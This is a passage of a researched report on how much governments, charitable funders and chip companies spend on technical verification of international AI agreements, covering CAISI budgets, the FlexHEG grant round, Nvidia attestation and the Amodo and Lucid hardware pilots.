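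The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would employ 80–150 technical staff and have its own high-security computing facility. Some tests require full access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. CAISI+ would therefore have to keep them on machines that could withstand attacks by hostile states.

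Such a facility could be useful for verification as well as testing. The Federation cites an estimate that a cluster for verifying and evaluating frontier AI would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. A verifier might use such a cluster to repeat a sample of another party's computations. But the Institute for Progress warns that security and verification can conflict, because some verification equipment gives hackers and disloyal employees more ways to gain access. It recommends separate facilities for the two purposes, so the setup money for CAISI+ would pay for only part of what verification needs.

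The table lists the main figures for CAISI. All of them belong mainly in the wide count, except the two for NIST as a whole.

| Sum | What it covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $55m | All NIST work on AI, 2026 | Congress's instruction | Federal Budget IQ |
| $56.0m | All NIST work on AI, 2026 | Enacted level | NIST |
| Up to $10m | CAISI, 2026 | Congress's instruction | Federal Budget IQ |
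| About $15m | CAISI, 2026, including part of a loan | Think tank's estimate | Institute for Progress |
| $27m | CAISI, 2027 | Request | NIST |
| Up to $15m | CAISI, 2027, including chip-security grants | House committee's recommendation | House Appropriations Committee |
| $84m a year | CAISI with 184 staff | Proposal | Institute for Progress |
| $67–155m a year, plus $155–275m to set up | CAISI+ | Proposal | Federation of American Scientists |

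Some of the money for a larger center might come from elsewhere in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Progress says NIST's leaders can decide how to spend roughly 70% of the account that funds its laboratories. The department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay CAISI to run tests for them. A proposed law, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work.

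NIST may have less freedom than this suggests. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies need approval from the appropriations committees before they cut or move money from the programs listed in the 2026 agreement. Under the administration's plans, the laboratory account would also shrink from $844 million in 2026 to $729 million in 2027, excluding one-time projects chosen by members of Congress. Any extra money for CAISI would come from laboratories already making cuts.

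### DARPA and the National Science Foundation

CAISI's budget is mostly for testing finished models, but verification also requires building new devices. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress recommended that DARPA start a program to fund complete prototypes that let AI companies prove how they are using their chips without giving away secrets. The institute argues that the work is urgent for national security but too far from a commercial product for industry to do alone. It did not propose a budget, but elsewhere it describes $84 million as the cost of a medium-sized DARPA project. That is more than four times Tom Milton's upper estimate of worldwide spending to date under the narrow count.

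The institute wants the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest federal funder of university research in computer science, to pay for the underlying science. It suggests the X-Labs program, which is meant for problems that university and industry laboratories cannot easily solve. Verification seems a reasonable fit, because the equipment costs too much for most university laboratories and the results may never make a profit. Congress would not have to approve new money. The institute says NSF should not fund the work if philanthropists do, because NSF's funds are limited.

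Those funds could soon shrink sharply. The administration has asked for $4.0 billion for NSF in 2027, a cut of $4.8 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. Congress rejected most of the cuts to science agencies the administration proposed for 2026, and it may do so again. Even so, a new field with around 50 researchers would be competing with established fields whose budgets were under threat.

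NSF also received $30 million in 2026 for a pilot program that gives researchers access to AI computing. Verification researchers could use it to develop software, such as methods for telling training from inference. It would be less useful to researchers who need to attach devices to the hardware or try to break it, because the owner of a shared computer is unlikely to allow either.

### The United Kingdom and other governments

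The United Kingdom spends much more on its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) than the United States spends on CAISI. The British institute started with £100 million, or about $125 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its planned budget is now £60 million a year, or $75 million at the same exchange rate. That is five times the $15 million CAISI had in 2026 and almost three times the 2027 request. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of total government spending.

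This money, like CAISI's budget, belongs mainly in the wide count. The formal verification program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency belongs in none of the three counts.

Milton's estimate for the narrow count includes money from every funder, so if he is right, governments have spent less than £15 million on the work it covers. However, he may not know about classified projects or work inside China.

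Ten governments, including those of Canada, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, belong to an international network of AI institutes. The Institute for Progress wants the network to work with China and other non-members on verification techniques, partly because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in third countries. Such joint work could fall under the narrow count.

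Intelligence agencies may already be doing some of the work a verifier would need, but they do not publish what they spend on it. The institute wants US agencies to use satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales data to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power and how they use it. It compares this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA. NNSA's published budget includes a good deal of research on monitoring foreign nuclear programs without their cooperation, while NIST's includes no equivalent for foreign data centers. Public budgets therefore probably understate government spending on AI monitoring by more than they understate spending on nuclear monitoring.

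## What charitable funders have paid for

The US budget has no line item for verifying agreements about AI, so the most detailed records of spending on this work come from charitable funders. The best record covers one round of grants in 2024 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund helps wealthy donors choose projects, mostly ones meant to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

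### The FlexHEG round

The 2024 round paid for research on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG is a proposed secure processor that would sit with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case and check that the chip's work complied with agreed rules. Instructions would have to pass through the secure processor before reaching the AI chip, and the device would stop working if it detected tampering. The rules might limit the size of training runs or require a license for large ones. The parties to an agreement could change the rules later through a software update that they controlled jointly.

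The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) reports that three donors expected to give a total of $4.1 million: $2.7 million from Jaan Tallinn, $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson, and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies.

| Recipient ($ thousands) | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson | Total |
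|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | 1,094 | 0 | 135 | 1,229 |
| Earendil, security layers | 682 | 0 | 96 | 778 |
| Earendil, standards infrastructure | 547 | 0 | 17 | 564 |
| TamperSec | 376 | 0 | 85 | 461 |
| **All companies** | **2,699** | **0** | **333** | **3,032** |
| University of Southern California | 0 | 493 | 19 | 512 |
| Oregon State University | 0 | 254 | 17 | 271 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | 0 | 209 | 24 | 233 |
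| **All universities** | **0** | **956** | **60** | **1,016** |
| Mila, a Canadian AI institute | 0 | 23 | 6 | 29 |
| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| **Total** | **2,699** | **1,000** | **400** | **4,099** |

Three companies were to receive 74% of the money, four universities 25%, and the two nonprofits 1%. Earendil's two projects total $1.342 million, slightly more than Amodo's award. These are intended awards, and the fund warned that some might fall through for practical reasons.

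All of Tallinn's money went to companies, and all of the Future of Life Institute's went to universities and nonprofits. The fund does not explain the split, but it may have been legally convenient, since an individual can usually give money to a company more easily than a charity can.

The round clearly belongs in the narrow count. In its call for applications, the Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted designs that could withstand attacks by states. It accepted that an attack might succeed, but wanted attacks to be too expensive to repeat across the tens of thousands of chips that frontier training needs.

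The fund also asked for working prototypes within 12 months, and for components to move from early concepts or laboratory tests to demonstrations in realistic conditions. Grantees might earn a bonus for finishing early, which the fund described as "trading money for speed". By default they had to release their designs as open source, which matters for verification because a rival government could then examine a device before relying on it. The fund allowed exceptions for parts such as tamper detection, where publishing the design might help an attacker.

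### How the fund set the amounts

Four "recommenders" assessed the applications, two of them anonymously. Each gave every application a marginal utility function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. A recommender might think, for instance, that a team's first $300,000 was essential for hiring engineers and the next $300,000 would add much less. The donors stated how much they valued following each recommender's judgment.

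Software then used these figures to simulate many ways of dividing the money. The recommenders discussed the applications and revised their estimates as the round went on, and the donors could adjust the final sums.

The method deliberately favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. That seems sensible for a young field where experts disagree about what will work. But the recommenders valued each application separately, and the published method has no step to ensure that the funded projects together produce a complete device.

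### What came of the grants

There is little public evidence of what the $4.1 million produced. The fund lists most of the awards as "general support", so its listings don't show what each team promised to build. If the teams received the money around the end of 2024, as planned, the 12-month prototypes would have been due around the end of 2025. The fund does not appear to have published a list of finished prototypes.

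Some grantees, including Amodo, are visibly still at work. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to use the physical properties of AI hardware to detect tampering. The topic is close to the round's purpose, though the workshop report does not connect the talk to the grant.

Engineers' ideas about what to build first have also changed. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya describes a workshop that the Future of Life Institute started for about 40 people, including two from TamperSec. The participants mostly agreed that the first product should combine monitoring devices outside the chips with a secure cluster for checking the prover's declarations, so that neither side would have to trust the other's chips. A FlexHEG would work beside the chip, so some of the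 2024 money probably went to a design that many practitioners no longer put first. Tamper-resistant cases would be useful in either design.

### Longview's call for proposals

Longview Philanthropy's 2025 funding call was broader, covering hardware-enabled mechanisms in general. These are features of AI chips or attached devices that help prove or restrict how the chips are used. Longview expected to award $2–10 million and listed five kinds of work.

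- **Designs and prototypes.** The priorities were chip location, offline licensing, limits on bandwidth, and sensors that infer from power use or heat what a chip is doing. Longview wanted a location system accurate to about 100–500 km. An early prototype already existed, but it relied on the server's ordinary processor being honest.
- **Tamper-resistant enclosures.** These had to fit leading Nvidia chips already in use, without slowing them much or blocking their cooling.
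- **Red teams.** Longview was open to paying dedicated teams of attackers or running competitions, and wanted results that would convince people without technical training.
- **A focused research organization.** This would be a single full-time team that would produce working FlexHEGs within two to three years.
- **Workshops and conferences.** Longview hoped to bring together fields that rarely meet, such as cryptography, hardware security and government.

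Longview suggested an initial grant of $2–10 million for the research organization alone, the same range as for the entire call. A grant at the upper end would have left nothing for the other four kinds of work unless Longview found more money.

Longview preferred mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, so it favored software updates and add-on devices over changes to chip design, which take effect only when manufacturers bring out a new generation of chips. It thought hardware would be most useful against a party that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. A device could deter such a party by making tampering expensive and likely to leave traces, with inspections and cameras as a second line of defense. Longview thought a state willing to break an agreement openly would probably defeat any mechanism, and an ordinary company with no wish to cheat would not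 need one.

The call also mentioned DARPA, but only in connection with tamper resistance. Longview invited proposals to work out what a larger effort, such as a DARPA program, would need to do. This planning costs much less than running the program, and it could save a government time if it later decided to fund one.

The amount Longview awarded is unclear. The call closed in June 2025, and Longview aimed to decide within three months of receiving a full application, but it does not appear to have published a list of winners. Longview later reported directing more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025 and named hardware-enabled mechanisms among the fields it helped to start. It shares reports on its private funds only with donors, which it says lets it support riskier or confidential projects.

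Its public fund is easier to track but seems to have paid for no verification hardware. It raised $1.5 million in 2025 and made six grants, for work such as AI policy, model evaluation and US-China discussions on AI and arms control.

Longterm Wiki's AI-written summary, *Longview Philanthropy*, reports that one of the private funds paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations. Even if that is right, the total does not show how much went to hardware.

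Longview's logo also appears on the cover image of the May 2026 workshop, which suggests that Longview helped pay for the event. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended. The organizers, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, then offered small, quick grants for research on the same topics.

### Later money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has not repeated the FlexHEG round. Its 2025 round was much larger, at $34.3 million, all from Tallinn. About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list Amodo, Earendil or TamperSec. They may not have applied, or may have had enough money from other sources.

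Some of the 2025 money probably paid for verification research, because it went to organizations that do such research. The table shows four of them, and all the money is listed as general support for the organization or one of its research centers.

| Recipient, 2025 round | Recommended | Of which conditional on outside donations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
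| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $719,000 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 | $0 |

These four awards total $3.9 million, or 11% of the round. All four organizations also do other work, so the amount spent on verification must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. More than half of the $3.9 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipients raised money elsewhere.

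For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, again from Tallinn. Its special themes were climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Verification projects could apply to the main round, where they would compete with every other kind of AI safety work.

**Coefficient Giving**, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a far larger funder. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants across all its causes since 2014, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. Its clearest involvement in verification is an incubator, announced in 2026, for people who want to start or join organizations working on problems like those discussed at the May workshop. The announcement gives no budget. One of its staff also spoke at the workshop, according to *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026).

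Coefficient Giving also supports FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that several funders committed money in 2025 for more researchers, a technical governance team, fellowships and events. It mentions verification only as part of the governance team's work, where the term means checking AI developers' safety claims. That work falls mostly under the wide count.

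**Schmidt Sciences**, another of FAR.AI's supporters, has been funding AI research on subjects other than checking agreements. One of its 2026 calls offered $50,000–750,000 for "unconventional compute", meaning alternatives to current AI chips. Another offered $300,000–1 million for ways to detect deception in language models. The projects in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* include one on formal verification, but the others are on subjects such as benchmarks and the long-term behavior of AI agents.

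**Foundational Research Grants**, a program at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more relevant. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* says the program supports outside technical teams working on AI and national security. A third-party listing, TheShareWay's *Foundational Research Grants*, includes hardware-based mechanisms for governing AI among the program's areas. Such projects could fall under the narrow or middle count. The program's published limit of $750,000 per project comes from a separate call, CSET's *Call for research ideas*, on making general-purpose AI systems reliable, so it is a poor guide to what the hardware work received.

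**The OpenAI Foundation**, which controls OpenAI, has by far the most money. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* reports that in 2026 the foundation committed at least that amount over the following year. One of its four areas is "AI resilience", its term for addressing harms from more capable AI. The first topics in that area include AI's effects on children and young people, and the announced plans do not mention verification. Spending 1% of that $1 billion on verification would more than double the FlexHEG round.

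A newer funding call comes closer to the narrow count. In autumn 2026, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, in collaboration with Macroscopic Ventures, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It lists acting as a neutral party in verifying agreements as one possible role for these countries. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on October 23 and decisions could take eight weeks, so the share for verification may not be settled until late December.

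Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* is a much smaller request, from one researcher who was still seeking money in October 2026. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and the researcher wants to make them cheap enough to prove how much computation a training run used. Coefficient Giving had already given the applicant about $60,000 for something else, so counting grants by recipient would wrongly include that sum as verification funding.

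Charitable funders and AI companies have together raised larger sums for general safety research. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with companies, governments and charities, has £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended, about eight times the FlexHEG round. The AI Safety Fund, supported by a group of leading AI companies, gave over $5 million to 11 projects. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes funding calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, but none on verification.

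### What the records miss

The FlexHEG round is therefore the only substantial charitable spending on verification with a published list of recipients and sums. At $1.25 to the pound, it comes to about £3.3 million, more than a fifth of Tom Milton's upper estimate for all spending worldwide. Any wider estimate has to rely heavily on people who know about unpublished grants.

General support grants are hard to classify. Counting all of RAND's $1 million as verification funding would greatly overstate the amount, but leaving it out would miss the salaries of people who work almost entirely on verification. Only the recipients could settle this, by reporting how much staff time and equipment spending goes to verification.

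Adding funders' announcements to recipients' would count some money more than once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for FAR.AI appears in the fund's 2025 list and, presumably, in FAR.AI's total of over $30 million. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $16 million in October 2024 for general support. If Longview passed any of that on to a hardware project, the same dollars could appear in three sets of accounts.

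### Relying on a few donors

Tallinn provided two-thirds of the FlexHEG money and 89% of what the companies received. Without his money, three companies would have shared $333,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires past recipients to apply again and changes its recommenders each round, so a company that hires engineers with a one-year grant can't be sure of another. NNSA's laboratories, by contrast, can see planned budgets for nuclear verification several years ahead.

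The other funders are not fully independent of each other either. Coefficient Giving supports Longview and FAR.AI, and FAR.AI helps run the workshop where researchers meet potential funders. If these funders shared a mistaken view about which technology mattered, a researcher who disagreed would have few other places to seek funding.

Future donations may depend on the AI industry. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock market listings (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This is especially awkward for verification, which is meant to make limits on AI development workable, because strict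 limits could reduce the value of the shares that donors hope to give away. The money might also run short just as governments became interested in an agreement.

American funders also have difficulty paying for work on the Chinese side. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 rules allow it to support nonprofits in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US", and it normally funds companies only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. Longview's call, however, was open to applicants from every country. Cankaya reports that China has essentially no research community for AI treaty verification, so someone would have to pay to train the Chinese engineers who would examine the devices.

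Even so, charitable donors paid for prototypes before any government had asked for them, and they could do it quickly. Applications for the FlexHEG round closed on October 6, 2024, and the fund expected to make awards by the end of December. Congress, by comparison, was almost four months late with its 2026 spending law.

The speed of charitable funding varies. An ordinary Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, but the fund also makes smaller "speculation grants", which usually arrive within a month of approval. Longview says it can act on urgent opportunities within days.

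Donors can also take risks more easily than government officials. If a prototype fails, a donor loses some money and is perhaps a little embarrassed, while an official who backed it might have to explain the failure to a congressional committee. This freedom helps most at the start, when several designs are plausible and a few hundred thousand dollars can rule one out. It helps less with buying equipment. The Institute for Progress estimates that a rack-scale AI system costs over $3 million, so buying one would have used up most of the FlexHEG round.

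## What chipmakers, AI developers and start-ups contribute

Chipmakers have contributed to AI verification largely unintentionally. Nvidia, AMD and Intel built security features so that customers could trust a chip running in someone else's building, and a verifier has much the same problem. Those features belong in the middle count. A few small firms do the engineering aimed at agreements between rivals.

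### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation lets a chip produce a signed statement about its own state. Nvidia uses it in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of data center chips. A program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, and the chip signs them using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The program sends the result to an Nvidia server, which compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, then returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, or whenever the customer asks.

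A pass means that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing. A verifier needs confidential computing to check that. This runs a program in an area sealed off even from the machine's owner and lets the processor attest to the code inside. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes today's versions as a patchwork. It proposes extending them across a whole data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that third parties could watch.

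Ordinary server processors offer sealed areas too. AMD's *Protecting the AI-Ready Data Center* promotes the company's version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts the memory of each virtual machine. Intel runs an attestation service that also covers two of Nvidia's AI chips, the H100 and the B200. This helps with older hardware, because Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which came after the H100. But Intel's service relies on evidence that an Nvidia chip produced, so it could expose a data center operator who lied but probably couldn't expose Nvidia if Nvidia lied.

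Nvidia's announcements of Fleet Intelligence give no development cost. Even if they did, it would be hard to decide how much to count as verification research, since companies would want most of these features to protect their models from theft even without an agreement about AI.

### Location software

A server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its replies, because signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives five milliseconds after the server sends its question, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 500 km. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal go faster. The weak point is that someone could copy the chip's signing key to a machine near the server and answer from there.

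Nvidia has developed location software that was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Customers install it themselves, and when Nvidia previewed its monitoring service, it stressed that the software was optional and could read data from a chip but not change how the chip works. The service's dashboard can group chips by site, but the groups reflect where the customer enrolled the chips, which is weak evidence of where they are.

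A smuggler would leave optional software off. The software is more useful when an honest customer wants to show compliance, or when a rule makes it compulsory, as a proposed US law on chip location would.

### Why control of the keys matters

Nvidia controls the root key from which its chips' certificates derive their authority, so it could certify a fake chip. It also writes the firmware, so it could release a version that reports false measurements, along with reference values that match them. A data center operator would find it hard to forge an attestation alone, but might find it easy with Nvidia's help.

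In an agreement between the United States and China, a company secretly helping its own government is a serious possibility. Chinese officials would have to believe that the US government had not secretly ordered or persuaded an American company to cooperate. American officials would have the same worry about attestations from Chinese-made chips.

China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia for questioning about verification functions, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia says its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It has also published the code of its monitoring program, so customers can see what data it collects. But the published code doesn't let them inspect the signing, which takes place inside the chip, or the comparison, which takes place on Nvidia's servers.

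How much a verifier can rely on these features therefore depends on who the verifier is. A US regulator checking an American cloud company could rely on them a good deal. Two rival states could use them as one layer among several, so a cheat would have to defeat the others too. Cankaya designed his system for rival states to work without chips that both sides trust.

### Nvidia's pledge to the United Kingdom

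On October 14, 2026, Nvidia pledged in-kind support worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that researchers would get $50 million a year of computing time from Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain. The parties had not yet agreed on the providers, the technical design or the commercial terms.

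The $250 million is a valuation, and the cost to Nvidia may be much lower. Dina points out that Nvidia is paying its own partners for access to computing that runs on Nvidia chips. If the partners spend some of that money on new hardware, part of it will come back to Nvidia.

Most of the pledged computing time would go to the wider UK safety community, and some to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. The research would cover secure agents, the security of open models and ways to reduce threats, and would use two Nvidia products. *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (trend, 2026) also mentions testing AI agents and links the pledge to UK AISI. None of these topics is verification of an agreement, so the pledge belongs in the wide count, on a separate line for in-kind support.

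Some of it could still reach verification researchers if they count as part of the "wider safety community". Like the National Science Foundation's computing pilot, it would be more useful to researchers who write software than to those who need to attach a device to a server or wipe its disks. The technical design was still undecided in October, so British officials had a chance to ask for a few racks that researchers could take apart.

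Even a small share of the pledge would matter. One year of it is $50 million, more than two and a half times Tom Milton's upper estimate of all spending to date under the narrow count, and 1% of that year's money would be $500,000.

### AI developers

According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers joined the July 2026 request asking the US government to support verification. It is unclear how much money, staff time or hardware OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give to verification themselves.

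AI developers have contributed some staff time to the field from the beginning. Amodo traces technical AI verification to a 2020 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google Research, universities and think tanks. The paper called for experts in hardware, security and cryptography to work on making claims about AI checkable.

The developers do give away large amounts of computing for other purposes. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) lists pledges to the Genesis Mission, a US government science program, of $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from AMD. These five pledges total $2.0 billion, so the $2.4 billion in the headline must include something else. The companies are giving AI tools and computing credits. They sell the same machine time to paying customers, and nobody had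 explained how they would reserve enough of it for scientists.

The most useful contributions to verification might be much cheaper. Some tools work for only one kind of claim, so Amodo is asking companies and governments for their priorities. An AI developer could answer with a few days of staff time. Developers could also record the details needed to repeat a computation, because outsiders cannot reconstruct those details later.

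### Amodo's pilot

Amodo, one of the companies in the 2024 FlexHEG round, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and the system re-runs computations to check them.

The pilot compares the results using a method from *DiFR* (2025). A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token partly at random. The computer derives these random choices from a number called a seed, so a trusted copy of the model with the same seed should choose almost all the same tokens. Small numerical errors cause occasional mismatches, and an altered model causes more.

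In tests, the method detected 4-bit quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. It reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens of output, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. A second version, which compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations, did as well with only two tokens.

These results would be useful to a customer who suspects a cloud company of serving a cheaper model than advertised. A state hiding a training run is harder to catch, because it could answer every declared prompt honestly while also doing the forbidden training, which comparing tokens would not reveal.

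Wiping memory is one way to counter hidden training. An operator has to store the results of that training until it can use them or send them out. If the verifier can make the operator erase everything from time to time and prove it has done so, those results are lost.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how the proof works. The verifier sends a short seed, from which the operator's machine must calculate enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline too short for the machine to recalculate them. A machine that keeps answering correctly must have stored the data, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

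Each piece of data, called a label, depends on others:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function, ‖ means joining the inputs end to end, and p₁ to pₖ are the points in the calculation that lead to point n. Nobody can calculate a point's label without first calculating the labels of the points that lead to it. If a cheat can calculate q hashes before the deadline and needs at least γ hashes to rebuild a missing label, the test is secure when q < γ. Amodo's processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second. With a deadline of one millisecond, q is about 40,900, which is below the engineers' γ of 65,536.

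The drawback is that many labels are too easy to rebuild, and the machine has to calculate and discard these to reach the harder ones. In one example, it would have calculated about 2,084 labels for every one it kept. Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller calculation, greatly reduced the time.

| What the machine wipes | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 130 GiB of memory, without chunks | About 61 hours | Calculated from measured speed |
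| GB200 tray, without disks, in chunks | About 43 minutes | Scaled up from H200 tests |
| One 1 TB disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| GB200 system with 15 TB of disks | Possibly over 24 hours | Scaled up from the single disk |

Amodo did not directly test the GB200, a newer Nvidia system. It also corrected its first published wipe times, which left out part of the security requirement. If the new estimate is right, a daily wipe without disks would take about 3% of a machine's time, which an operator might accept, but a wipe lasting a whole day would be useless as a daily check. Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once and to study data centers that keep storage away from the chips. Network switches also have memory, and how to wipe it is still an open question.

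Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares ways of computing fingerprints of network traffic, including on a separate processor that takes the work off the server's main one. Amodo does not appear to have published results for the pilot as a whole, so it is too early to say whether the parts work together.

### Lucid's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to assemble a complete verification system for a red team to attack. The project takes place inside a government-funded research institute, which the paper does not name. The first version adds verification equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, while they continue to run the institute's normal work.

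The system is meant to support claims about where the computing takes place, what the chips are doing and which model they have loaded. A small separate computer starts before the server, checks the server's firmware and signs readings of its power use. Other equipment limits and measures network traffic without keeping its contents. Another machine compares the results with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. The claim about the model relies on attestation by the server's own processors, and so partly on Nvidia's keys. Lucid uses overlapping checks so that one compromised part does not defeat the whole system.

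The host institute plans the attacks, and Lucid does not see the plan in advance. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data out through hidden channels and physically tamper with the equipment. Lucid and the institute agree on publication rules before the tests begin, which makes it harder to withhold a bad result.

Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. An error of that size could hide the work of one or two chips out of 16, but 10,000 out of 100,000, so a larger system would need better estimates or other checks. Lucid says that the design is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it up.

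Lucid published its description as the project was starting, before it had test results. The description reports Amodo's assessment that the algorithms for re-running computations have advanced well, but that the security of the servers that re-run them, the reporting of results and the safe installation of network taps are behind schedule. Amodo also found that nobody had started attacking a re-running system.

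In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing also offers qualified researchers free use of a cabinet in a data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they find. The offer comes with no promise of AI chips.

### The conflict of interest

All of these companies stand to gain or lose from the tools they are helping to build. Chipmakers could lose sales if verification made it practical to limit AI training. AI developers would be helping to design checks on themselves. Google would be in both positions because it designs its own AI chips and trains its models on them, so relying on an attestation from one of those chips would amount to trusting Google to report on itself.

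Start-ups have the opposite incentive, to make the technology sound more ready than it is, because they will benefit if governments require their products. Lucid's decision not to restrict the attackers is a sensible safeguard against this, at least if the institute publishes everything it finds.

In an Institute for Progress essay written in a personal capacity, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple doubt that companies would build verification hardware on their own, because none of the usual industry players has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. But they think chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers have to be closely involved, or the hardware will not fit those companies' machines. A data center operator will not install a device that slows its chips or gets in the way of repairs. Ammann and Dalrymple propose that a separate research program prove the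 technology in the open, where outsiders can look for backdoors, and that industry then turn it into a product.

They also argue that honest companies would benefit from being able to prove their claims, as honest used-car sellers did from odometers. That seems right, although dishonest sellers soon began tampering with odometers.

Amodo and Lucid have shown that outsiders can tap cables, measure power and wipe most of a machine's memory, but only the chipmaker can change what is inside the chip. Nvidia, for example, would know best how to shrink the drivers that take up some of the memory Amodo cannot wipe. The conflict of interest is therefore most serious for attestation and other features inside the chip, because a verifier cannot get them from anyone else. A chipmaker could ease doubts by letting both sides inspect its firmware, or by adding signing keys that each side controls. Either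 step would expose some trade secrets or take up factory time, and ordinary customers have little reason to ask for it.

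## How small the AI effort is beside the nuclear one

In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated that past spending under the narrow count was less than £15 million, and possibly only £5–10 million. Milton also estimated that the field had about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects worldwide, with at most two projects employing more than five full-time staff.

Milton's firm, Amodo, would gain from more funding. He argues in his article that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead, which is plausible only if everyone else has spent very little. His figures may still be right, but if they are wrong, they are more likely to be too low than too high.

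### Counting the people

The Institute for Progress estimated that barely 50 people were working on technical AI verification, more than three times Milton's figure. Both could be right, because Milton counted full-time engineers, while the institute's figure could include students, professors who spend a day a week on the subject, and researchers who analyze designs without building anything. The institute called its own number optimistic, so it is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. If 15 engineers worked full time and another 35 people gave a quarter of their time, their work would add up to about 24 full-time jobs.

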